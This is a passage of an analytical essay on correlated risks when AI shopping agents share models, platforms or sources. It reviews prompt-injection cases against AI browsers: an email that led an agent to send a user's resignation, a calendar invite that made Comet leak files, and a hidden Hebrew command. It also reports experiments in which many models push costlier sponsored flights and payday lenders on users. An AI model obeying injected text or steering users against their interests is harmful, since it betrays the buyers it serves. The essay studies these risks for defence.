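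In shopping, the buyers are the evaluators, so this result gives them little reassurance. If the goods are flats to let, it implies that tenants get worse flats on average, while the landlords who find a tenant get the one they like best. The result does show that shared evaluation need not shut out more sellers. When each landlord has one flat and the number of tenants is fixed, shared evaluation changes which landlords are left with empty flats, but not how many.

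#### When sellers can influence the ranking

Peng and Garg assume that applicants can't influence the errors in their evaluations. But a seller can reword a listing, test it on a public version of the model, and repeat until the model's estimate of the product rises. Every agent on that model may then overrate the product. Sellers of bad products have the most to gain from this, so the errors would be related to quality. Their finding that extra applications don't help also no longer holds, because each new wording gives the seller another chance at a higher estimate.

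The bound of 2 is fragile too. A trick could lift the worst of 20 pairs of gloves to the top of an otherwise perfect ranking 10% of the time, pushing the best pair to second. The more accurate ranking that swaps those two and leaves the other 18 in place would never occur. This violates stochastic consistency, even though the ranking is right 90% of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a version of the theorem for biased rankings. In slightly rewritten form, if the wrong order of two candidates can be up to r times as likely as the right one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + r². This limit is 2 when r is 1, 5 when r is 2, and 101 when r is 10. No finite r is large enough for the glove trick, so the theorem gives no limit there. With no condition on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, though Kleinberg and colleagues describe their example of this as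 unrealistic. Losing the guarantee doesn't make a large loss likely. If the gloves never run out, the trick spoils only a tenth of purchases.

Both papers make other assumptions that can fail when agents buy products. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that no candidate is worth less than nothing, but a counterfeit charger that starts a fire does more harm than buying no charger at all. Peng and Garg assume that each firm has a fixed number of places and each applicant can take only one. A glove maker, however, can fill a million orders, so one overrated product can take all its competitors' sales. Most importantly for correlated vulnerabilities, both papers compare averages, which don't reflect how many mistakes happen at once.

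### One repair can protect everyone

Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 paper on the Microsoft monoculture, and later said in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that the risk had grown. But by 2010 he had found three flaws in the argument against monocultures, which he described in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus software, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems provide very little variety, and an attacker who needs only one way into a network can choose the weaker one. RedMonk (2003) had also argued that adding a second system raises costs, because a company then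 has to watch for flaws in both.

Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous, but considered protecting the existing systems more important. For buying agents, the point about different settings is weaker, because customers of one vendor usually share its safeguards as well as its model. But the case for repair is stronger, because a vendor that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, while Slammer spread because many users hadn't installed Microsoft's fix.

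The US Air Force faced a similar choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on its new desktop computers. It asked for a workshop, which Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University summarised in a report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They distinguished attacks by what they exploit:

- **Bad settings.** Monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one safe configuration for every machine.
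- **Flaws in the software itself.** Monoculture makes these attacks worse, since one attack works everywhere.
- **Trust between machines.** Variety can make these attacks easier, because the attacker can enter through whichever machine is weakest and move on to those that trust it.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defends combining a monoculture with software that automatically varies the details of each copy. A vendor of buying agents can choose safe settings, such as spending limits and approval rules, for all its customers. Prompt injection is more like a flaw in the software, but rearranging a program in memory, as Windows Vista did, wouldn't stop it, because the malicious instructions are in the text the model reads.

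#### What AI companies have repaired

AI companies now use automated attackers to find these tricks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is an LLM that writes an injection, tries it on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the text. In one case it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, although the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against newly discovered attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

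OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that learned by playing against a varied group of defending models. OpenAI then used the attacks it found to train GPT-5.6. An early version of the attacker discovered one type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind. A vendor with 2% of the market could hardly afford that, which is some evidence that security improves with scale.

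One set of safeguards can also protect several models. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that adapted its methods. Improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate on four models from 7.6–11.1% to 1.4–2.4%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on browser agents succeeded against the newer Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios.

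Improvements like these raise the market share a model needs before attacking it is profitable. In the earlier glove example, cutting the trick's success rate from 10% to 2% raises this break-even share from 2.5% to 12.5%. That would protect small vendors' customers from a profit-seeking attacker, but the most popular models would still be worth attacking.

#### What happens before the repair

Attackers can keep profiting from a flaw until someone fixes it. Zenity Labs, a security research group, told Perplexity on October 22, 2025 that a calendar invitation could make its Comet browser leak files from the user's computer. Perplexity classed the flaw as critical. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, the researchers found a way around the first fix on January 27, 2026, and Perplexity issued another on February 11. Zenity confirmed two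 days later that the attack no longer worked, 114 days after reporting it. If a shopping trick spoiled 2,000 purchases a day, it would spoil 6,000 if fixed in three days and 228,000 if fixed in 114.

Those 114 days began when friendly researchers reported the flaw. When a dishonest seller exploits a flaw, the vendor first has to notice that something is wrong. The Comet repair was also easy to define, because Perplexity could block the agent from opening local files. A vendor can't block a shopping agent from reading listings, because the agent needs them to shop.

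Fixing one attack also leaves others open. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026, and comments that "None is a lone bug." In August, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had got past the defences of Atlas and other AI browsers. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, including models already in use by customers. In a test on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, so human testing had missed most of what an attacker with a similar tool could have found.

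The best test results don't always cover the kind of attack that matters for shopping. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 rarely fell for attacks that arrived directly through chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content, which would include product listings, succeeded more often. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

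Identical agents could in principle warn each other about attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that copies of the same program share the work of watching for attacks and alert one another. That works best when an attack leaves clear signs, such as a crash. An attack that makes an agent buy slightly worse gloves leaves almost none, and the buyer may be happy with them.

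Stable biases are even harder to repair. A vendor can detect a position bias by shuffling the same list many times and counting how often the model picks each position. To correct it, the vendor has to decide how much the order should matter, since a good shop often puts better products first. A preference for famous brands raises the same difficulty, because fame is sometimes a sign of quality. Neither bias necessarily comes from one faulty part that the vendor can replace, and retraining the model to reduce one bias may change others.

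## The case that the common weakness lies in platforms and information sources

Suppose a manufacturer's product data describes a pair of ski gloves as waterproof when they aren't. Shops copy the data, a review site repeats the claim in its list of the best gloves, and agents built on five unrelated models each read one of these pages. All of the agents may recommend the gloves, even though none of them has reasoned badly. They can't test the gloves themselves, so they depend on what other people have written.

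On this view, splitting buyers among five models doesn't protect them if every agent reads and believes the same false page. Retraining the models doesn't help much either, because a false claim that appears where product facts normally do doesn't look like an attack. Somebody has to correct the page. A platform could do that once and protect agents on every model, but platforms also make money by influencing what people buy.

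A 2026 Wharton School study of shopping agents reportedly found that a single review source could swing recommendations by nearly 100 percentage points, enough to take a product from almost never recommended to almost always recommended. This is presumably the largest effect rather than a typical one. Such a source would mislead many agents together only if they all used it, just as false commentary can mislead all the simulated traders only if they all read it.

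Some evidence suggests that agents share fewer sources than this argument assumes. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, reports that the sources shown varied between systems. Repeating the same request changed the recommended products and kept turning up new sources. However, the sources a system displays aren't necessarily the ones that shaped its answer, and different articles may repeat the same manufacturer's claim.

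### A simulated shop with a biased agent

The most detailed argument about platforms comes from a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026). It models a shop with six sellers, one platform and one buying agent that acts for all the customers. The sellers' products range in quality from 0.90 to 0.20 and in price from 0.49 to 0.32. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price, so the best product gives a buyer 0.41 and the worst gives −0.12.

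Each seller chooses how much to exaggerate its description, from 0 to 3, and how much to bid for a prominent place, from 0 to 2. The platform chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and ranks the products by:

(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × bid / 2

The value of *w* ranges from 0, where only quality counts, to 1, where only payment counts. The platform also decides who gets a badge such as "Top Pick" and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better by comparison.

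The agent gives each product a score:

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The bonuses represent its biases:

| What affects the agent | Who controls it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the top three positions | Platform | +0.90 |
| First position | Platform | a further +0.40 |
| Last position | Platform | +0.15 |
| Badge | Platform | +1.20 |
| Decoy | Platform | +0.40 |
| Exaggerated description | Seller | up to +1.50 |
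| "Sponsored" label | Follows from the seller's bid | −0.35 |

A product's chance of being chosen is proportional to *e* raised to its score. The first position adds 1.30 to the score in total, which makes a product about 3.7 times as likely to win as it would be in the middle of the list. Once the agent has weighed quality against price, the best and worst products differ by only 0.054, so the position bonus is about 24 times as large as the gap between them.

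The platform and sellers learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a running estimate of how profitable every available action is, usually takes the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. They can't communicate. Affonso ran each version of the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured the last 8,000:

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
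|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality and sellers are honest | 0.303 | |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers; the platform ranks by quality | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers lose 37.1%, compared with the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects simply added up. Affonso attributes the extra 19.7 points to the platform and sellers each making it more profitable for the other to exploit buyers. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" and argues that it would be hard to address under competition law because there is no agreement. The platform's income rises from zero to only 0.027 per sale, while buyers lose 0.112, about four times as much, and sellers' profits also fall.

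The 27.0% figure is hard to interpret because the platform couldn't earn anything in that run. Its only income in the model is a share of the winning seller's bid, and the sellers always bid zero, so the platform can't have learned that selling the top position is profitable. The 19.7 points also depend on this run, but the 37.1% loss doesn't, because it comes from the joint run, where sellers could bid.

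#### Why payment for position matters so much

When the platform ranks by quality, exaggeration by sellers helps buyers. The model's formulas suggest this is because a description has the most influence in the first position, which quality ranking gives to the best product. If all six sellers exaggerate as much as they can, the formulas give a surplus of about 0.34, close to the simulated 0.333. Affonso's explanation is that better sellers earn more from each sale and can spend more on their descriptions, but that cannot be the reason, because exaggeration is free in the model.

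The same effect hurts buyers once a seller can buy the first position. Affonso tested this by fixing *w*, the weight that the ranking gives to payment, and letting only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% when *w* was 0, 0.33, 0.5 or 0.67, but cut it by 69.2% when *w* was 1. As long as quality has some weight, the better product wins whenever two sellers bid the same amount. If only payment counts, the seller of the worst product can win the top position as easily as any other seller who pays the same.

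Affonso describes this as a switch with no middle setting. The test doesn't establish that, because it included no runs with *w* between 0.67 and 1, where the harm might rise gradually. In longer runs where the platform chose for itself, *w* averaged 0.73. Only rankings by payment alone had a *w* above that average, so the platform must have used them in nearly a fifth of rounds or more.

#### How much of the harm comes from position bias

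Affonso also tested every combination of the four biases. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%, which is 79% of the 37.1% loss with all four on. Badges alone produced a loss of 22.1%, decoys had almost no effect, and exaggeration alone left buyers 10.3% better off. Affonso concludes that eliminating position bias would remove nearly 80% of the harm. But in the run that tests this directly, with only the other three biases on, the loss was 13.6%, a smaller but still large reduction of about 63%.

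Each of these percentages compares a market with an honest market served by the same kind of agent, and that comparison hides something important. Affonso's formulas also give the surplus for an agent that has no biases at all:

| Agent and market | Best product chosen | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Biased agent, honest platform and sellers | 61% | 0.303 |
| Biased agent, platform and sellers both learn | 36% | 0.191 |
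| Unbiased agent | 17% | about 0.14 |

The unbiased agent is nearly immune to exploitation, but only because it chooses almost at random (with six products, pure chance would pick the best one 17% of the time). Buyers do better with the biased agent, even after everyone has learned to exploit it. The biased agent's biases amount to trust in the platform's ranking and badges, and in an honest market that trust accounts for nearly all of its good judgement. Removing only the position bias would leave buyers with a surplus of about 0.19, roughly the same as before.

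The simulation shows platforms mattering more than models because it assumes an agent that can hardly tell good products from bad ones without the platform's help. An LLM that reads the reviews and notices that a glove leaks would depend on the ranking much less. When Affonso cut all the biases by three quarters, the loss from exploitation fell to 10.9%.

#### An equation in place of a language model

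No LLM took part in the simulation. Affonso set the bonuses from published measurements, including tests of position bias in shopping agents, but some, such as the badge bonus, come from research on human customers. The badge bonus seems high. It makes a product 3.3 times as likely to win against any given rival, whereas a field study Affonso cites found that endorsed services received about 41% more orders.

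Affonso also argues in the introduction that AI agents are easier to exploit than people because a sales tactic that works on one customer fails on another, while an agent given the same input makes the same biased choice millions of times. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it, because no run replaces the agent with a varied human population. In the closest run, customers overrule the agent half the time and, unlike real customers, always pick the best product when they do, yet buyers still lose 15.1%.

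Experiments at the MIT Media Lab found that agents were far more susceptible than people to changes in order, price, ratings and short persuasive messages. Some of that is good, because a buyer wants an agent to respond to price. The experiments also don't show that agents are all influenced in the same direction, only that they are easier to influence than people. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit that expresses the effect of list order and sellers' messages as an equivalent change in price, gives each model a separate profile instead of placing them all on one scale. If those profiles differ enough, a ranking designed to exploit one model will work less well on another.

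Affonso has one set of runs with a mixed population, but the mixture is narrow. Some agents have the full biases and others have the same biases at half strength:

| Agents with full-strength biases | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% |
| 75% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 32.2% |
| 25% | 28.1% |
| 0% | 21.9% |

The mixed populations lose slightly more than a weighted average of the two extremes, perhaps because the platform and sellers adapt to the agents that are easiest to exploit. But the simulation can't show whether a variety of models would protect buyers, because every agent in every run favours the first position, badges and exaggeration. No run mixes agents that favour the first item with agents that favour the last, or agents that respond to different wording.

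### One sponsor's instruction, many models

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington, comes closer to testing that with real LLMs and flights. A model acts as the booking assistant on a travel site, and the site's instructions mention an arrangement with sponsoring airlines. When a customer asks for help getting to Mumbai, the model can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another on a comparable schedule for $500–700. Fifteen of the 23 models favoured the sponsored flight more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

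This is good evidence that a company can plug in almost any popular model and use it to steer customers. No seller has to find a flaw in each model, because the weakness comes in with the instructions. Still, the models don't all behave alike. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with freely downloadable weights and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each test:

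| What the model did | Lowest of 12 models | Highest of 12 models | Average of the ten downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 17% | 81% | 47% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight after the customer had asked to book the other one | 8% | 95% | 42% |
| Promoted sponsored study tools to someone with a maths problem | 1% | 100% | 68% |
| Promoted payday lenders to someone in financial distress | 79% | 100% | 96% |

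For payday loans, switching among these twelve models would barely help the customer, though WisPaper (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus, which is outside this group, refused to promote harmful services in the original study. For flights, the choice of model matters a lot. At the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight costs $750 more. The average customer would lose about $130 on the least compliant model, $350 if the site divided its customers equally among the ten downloadable models, and $610 on the most compliant one. Using a variety of models replaces one model's result with an average, which still leaves harm and helps only customers who would otherwise have got a worse-than-average model.

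The shared instruction also makes the harm rise and fall at the same time across models. If the site signs a sponsorship deal on Monday, customers on every model become more likely to overpay from that day, though the increase differs by model. Average rates don't measure how closely the mistakes coincide, but they do show that one business decision can change the rate for every model.

The exact rates are uncertain. Maier and colleagues found that details missing from the original description could change a result by tens of percentage points. In an early version of their setup, the measured rate for sponsored flights was 4.7% because the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, compared with roughly 71% in the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

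Customers could also defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero across the two from OpenAI. So the models could compare the flights, and the sponsor's instruction worked mainly when the customer hadn't asked for a comparison. This defence is much less useful in a fully delegated purchase, where nobody looks at the table, and it requires the platform to let the agent see the cheaper flight.

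A sponsored choice doesn't always leave the buyer worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot made participants considerably more likely to choose randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and the chatbot and search groups didn't differ significantly in which they chose. But e-books are a matter of taste, whereas almost anyone would consider paying twice as much for a comparable flight a loss.

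### Agents that belong to the shop

In the flight experiments, the company that wrote the instructions also profited from the sponsored sale. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, two law professors, expect this to become common. They argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that if dominant retail platforms control the leading agents, those agents may favour the platforms' products and interests. Customers can usually tell when a salesperson is being pushy, but bias may be much harder to detect and challenge in an agent that presents its choice as neutral optimisation.

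Bartholomew and Becher add that consumer law assumes a person is weighing up the purchase. Rules against misleading advertising protect that person's judgement, and mandatory labels provide information for people to read. An agent that decides which products to show, which sellers to prioritise and when to buy takes over most of this process, and they think it becomes part of the market's infrastructure.

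The argument that identical agents are easy to repair is weakest here. Perplexity had a strong incentive to stop its browser from leaking files. A retailer whose agent quietly favours the retailer's own brand has no such incentive, because the agent is working as the retailer intends. Using several models wouldn't help either if the retailer gives them all the same instructions and product list.

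Bartholomew and Becher give reasons to expect favouritism but don't measure it in any retailer's agent. The flight experiments show that most models would go along with favouritism, but they don't show that retailers practise it. A retailer that favours its own interests too heavily may lose customers, particularly if they can easily compare its offers with others. To make comparison easier, Bartholomew and Becher propose letting people take their preferences and purchase histories to a competing agent. They also propose standardised, externally audited labels that disclose which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers.

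In theory, a platform's own AI agent could widen customers' choice even though the platform controls it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that supplies the AI and decides whether it only assists customers or selects products for them. Without AI, customers in the model have difficulty finding products sold elsewhere. The AI can also reach those products, so sellers on the platform face new competition. This assumes that the agent does show outside products. Amazon's Buy for Me tool buys from other shops for the customer, but Amazon still decides what the tool offers.

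### Varying the models while the shop stays the same

If buyers switch to a variety of models and nothing else changes, harm should fall if shared models are the main weakness, but hardly change if platforms and sources are. An experimenter could test this by giving the same requests to agents on one model and to agents on five, with the same listings, reviews and ranking. A second test would use one model and five separate sets of sources. Both tests would need products with a known best choice.

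The experimenter should measure the spread as well as the average loss. Suppose that two agents on the same model with the same sources make errors with a correlation of 0.30, and that 2% of a million buyers are fooled in an average week. If the buyers move to five equally popular models, the result depends on how correlated the errors of different models are when they read the same pages (the correlations are invented):

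| | Correlation between different models | Average correlation over all pairs | Standard deviation of buyers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one model | | 0.30 | 77,000 |
| Five models, sources matter most | 0.25 | 0.26 | 71,000 |
| Five models, models matter most | 0.05 | 0.10 | 44,000 |

Five models would reduce the spread by about 7% if the sources cause most of the harm and by about 42% if the models do. The harm may also require both. If an agent buys the wrong gloves only when it reads a false page and is vulnerable to that kind of page, changing either the sources or the models would help.

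The flight experiments already vary the model under a fixed instruction, but they don't let the travel site respond, as a real platform would. A ranking tuned to one model may work badly on five different models at first and better after a few weeks of trial and error, so the experimenter should let the platform and sellers adapt to the new mix of models before measuring the harm.

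## Whether different agents make the same choices and the same mistakes

The correlations in the last example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Some researchers who compare models from different companies count how often two agents recommend the same product, while others count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Neither measurement shows how often the same trick works on both models, because ordinary tests contain no tricks.

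Most of the evidence is about whether agents choose the same products, which is easy to measure and interests companies that want to sell through AI. But this evidence is the least informative about ρ, the correlation between agents' failures, because good agents agree on good products.

### How much two companies' recommendations overlap

In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sent 215 requests for commercial recommendations to OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. They measured the overlap in recommended brands with the Jaccard index, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one model recommends gloves from brands A, B, C and D, and the other recommends C, D, E and F, the lists share two of six brands, so the index is 0.33.

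The index averaged 0.35 between the two companies, and this average hardly varied across four batches of tests. When the same model answered the same request twice, the index was between 0.50 and 0.61.

Jack and colleagues describe the companies' models as disagreeing about two thirds of the time. That sounds worse than it is, because a brand that one model swaps for another counts as two disagreements, one on each list. If two lists are equally long and have an index of J, they share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their brands. An index of 0.35 therefore means that about 52% of each list also appears on the other, compared with 67% to 76% for one model asked twice. Switching companies changes about half the list, but simply asking again changes a quarter to a third of it. (The comparison isn't perfectly like for like, since the 0.35 pools two settings for how long each model reasons, while the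 repeat figures use one setting at a time.)

The two companies' models also seem to find brands in different ways. In 43% to 52% of the Claude models' recommendations, and 8% to 29% of those from OpenAI's models, the brand appeared nowhere in the recorded searches or search results. These brands may have come from the models' training data, so a false review page might mislead OpenAI's models more often. But Jack and colleagues didn't record the full text of the pages that the models opened, so some of these brands may have come from those pages.

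#### Brands that neither model found

One number in the same paper seems to show near-perfect agreement. For brands that neither company's model recommended, Jack and colleagues recorded how far each brand got. It could be absent from both the search and the answer, turn up in the search but not the answer, or appear in the answer without a recommendation. The two models matched in 95.1% of 7,763 combinations of a request and a brand:

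| | Claude: never appeared | Claude: found but not mentioned | Claude: mentioned but not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT: never appeared** | 7,313 | 117 | 82 |
| **GPT: found but not mentioned** | 114 | 21 | 36 |
| **GPT: mentioned but not recommended** | 30 | 4 | 46 |

Almost all of the agreement comes from the 7,313 cases in the top left, where neither model came across the brand. The researchers checked 533 brands, many of them obscure, and no answer could mention more than a few. Each model missed about 96% or 97% of the brands, so two models that missed brands independently at these rates would still agree 93.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that actually occurs, is only 0.29.

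Without those 7,313 cases, agreement falls to 14.9%. That figure understates agreement, since it excludes most of the agreements and keeps every disagreement. The 107 cases where both models had at least encountered the brand seem to give a fairer comparison. The models treated the brand the same way in 63% of them, compared with 48% expected by chance.

Jack and colleagues put more weight on how agreement varies with a brand's fame. Agreement rises from 81.2% for category leaders to 99.6% for regional brands. But the share of brands that neither model found rises with it, from 76.8% to 99.6%. So the pattern mostly shows that both models fail to find obscure brands, and it shows very little about whether they judge products alike.

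This still matters to a small glove maker, who gains nothing from customers using two agents if neither agent ever finds its gloves. But the 95.1% figure excludes every brand that either model recommended, so it can't measure how often one company's customers see a brand that the other company's customers miss.

All four authors work at a company called Unusual, and they write for marketing teams deciding whether to pay for a separate plan for each AI system. A finding that one fix works everywhere is convenient for anyone who advises those teams. To their credit, they report the kappa and the 14.9%.

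### When another agent picks the same product

A figure published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz looks much higher. In *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, Moore and Moore (2026) tested four competing agents (Muse, Dots, Grok Bot and Instinct) on 1,270 requests for physical products and software. When one agent picked a product, at least one of the other three also picked it 73% of the time. All four had the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases.

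An agent has three chances to find a match here, so the 73% says less about any two agents than it seems to. Four agents can split in five ways:

| How the four agents split | Picks that another agent shares | Pairs of agents that agree |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Three against one | 75% | 3 of 6 |
| Two against two | 100% | 2 of 6 |
| One pair, two alone | 50% | 1 of 6 |
| All different | 0% | 0 of 6 |

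If all four agents agree on a quarter of requests, those requests account for 25 of the 73 points, and other splits must account for the remaining 48. Two agents chosen at random would agree 57% of the time if those splits were all three-against-one, and 41% if they were all two-against-two. Both estimates assume that the two published numbers describe each agent's top pick on the same requests. Two agents in the study therefore probably agree about half the time, which is close to the 52% of each list that the two companies' models shared, although that figure compares lists of brands rather than choices of a single product.

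Some of these matches could also be due to chance. Some requests offered only two options, such as Adobe or Descript for video editing. If four agents chose at random between two options, 88% of their picks would match at least one other agent's. With 20 products to choose from, only 14% would. The 73% is therefore much less impressive if many requests were two-way comparisons than if most were open-ended.

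Moore and Moore suggest that the agents agree because they look at few products. Muse, the only one of the four that fully shows its research, usually starts with Meta's own catalogue and retrieves at most 50 options. When it also uses a browser, it looks at three product pages on average. It then chooses mainly on price and reviews. The other agents may work similarly, but that is an inference from the overlap in their choices.

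The agents' choices changed with what the buyer asked for. They chose the cheaper Shark FlexStyle hairdryer over the Dyson Airwrap in 91% of runs, but they chose the Dyson in 51% of runs when the buyer mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, and in 88% when the buyer planned to use the dryer every day. For general graphic design software they suggested Canva in 78% of runs and never Adobe, but they always chose Adobe when the buyer needed professional-level output. Real buyers' requests vary, so their purchases will vary more than the agents' answers to one broad request. But buyers who mention the same need may all switch together. If daily use isn't a good reason to pay for the Dyson, the buyers who mention it may all overpay.

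Agents that agree on a product may still buy it from different places, or fail to buy it. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports that in tests of Amazon's checkout, Grok Bot reached the basket every time and the other three agents never did. The agents also showed some common preferences among sellers. When two shops charged the same price, they chose the one with the better returns policy in 86% of tests. In 275 comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more trusted one, they recommended the trusted one 72% of the time. This preference for trusted sellers is reassuring unless sellers can easily fake trustworthiness, which would make it a common weakness.

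Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. The customers of its partner in the study, The Prompting Company, include Nvidia and Google. The article teaches businesses how to get agents to choose them, so both firms benefit if businesses think that agents have narrow shortlists and are worth trying to influence.

### Asking the same question many times

Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the AI tracking startup Gumshoe.ai reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. MediaPost reports that about 600 volunteers ran 12 fixed prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI would give the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100.

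Requiring identical lists is a very strict test, though. Suppose a model considers ten brands and includes each one in 70% of its answers, independently of the others. Two answers then contain exactly the same brands only 0.4% of the time, but on average they share 4.9 of the 9.1 brands that appear in at least one of them, a ratio of 0.54. This is within the range of 0.50 to 0.61 that Jack and colleagues report for repeated requests, so the two studies can both be right.

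This kind of randomness does little to protect a market, because independent variation between answers averages out over many buyers. Suppose a false page raises a bad product's chance of appearing from 10% to 70% for every buyer. Out of a million customers, about 700,000 will then see the product instead of 100,000, even if no two get the same list. Fishkin seems to accept something similar about brands. Search Engine Land reports that the study dismissed a brand's position in a single answer as meaningless, but left open that how often it appears over many answers might be informative.

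In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro 250 questions about five industries, five times each. All three named the same brand most often on 57.2% of questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. These figures are higher than those for single answers partly because repeating each question averages out some of the randomness. The models also had fewer ways to disagree, since the study tracked only ten brands per industry and 55 of the questions named at least one of them. The study counted mentions of a brand, which aren't always recommendations.

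GPT-5.2 and Gemini had no access to search in this study, and they agreed with each other more often than either agreed with Perplexity, which searches the web for every answer. That fits the idea that overlapping training data makes models alike even when they don't read the same pages. It doesn't show that searching makes agents differ, because only one of the three systems could search. Two systems that read the same search results might agree even more. Żatuchin also works at the company Rankfor.AI.

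These studies suggest that agents from different companies agree a lot but far from completely. Market shares also differed by model in the ACES experiments, which had models shop in a simulated store. None of the four studies of brand and product choice establishes which choices were mistakes.

### The same wrong answers on tests

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, so they can separate mistakes from good choices. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

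| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because good test questions include tempting wrong answers that lead even unconnected people to make the same mistakes. The HELM questions have only three wrong options each, and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. A shop has many more wrong products, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to shopping.

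When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. For two models from different companies on HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74% agreement on these joint errors if both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if both are one below. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy has a much smaller effect (45% agreement for the more accurate pair and 39% for the less accurate pair), and sharing a developer or a base architecture adds 7 or 8 points. A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

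According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, so the result doesn't depend on one way of counting.

This trend may partly be due to mistakes in the answer keys, however. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, and two excellent models each make independent errors on 3% of the rest, almost all of the errors they appear to share will be questions that both answered correctly. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors, so accuracy and error overlap would rise together even if the models had no real mistakes in common. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but it makes shared errors among the newest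 and most accurate models hard to estimate from old tests.

#### Judging job applicants

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, which is closer to matching a product to a request. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

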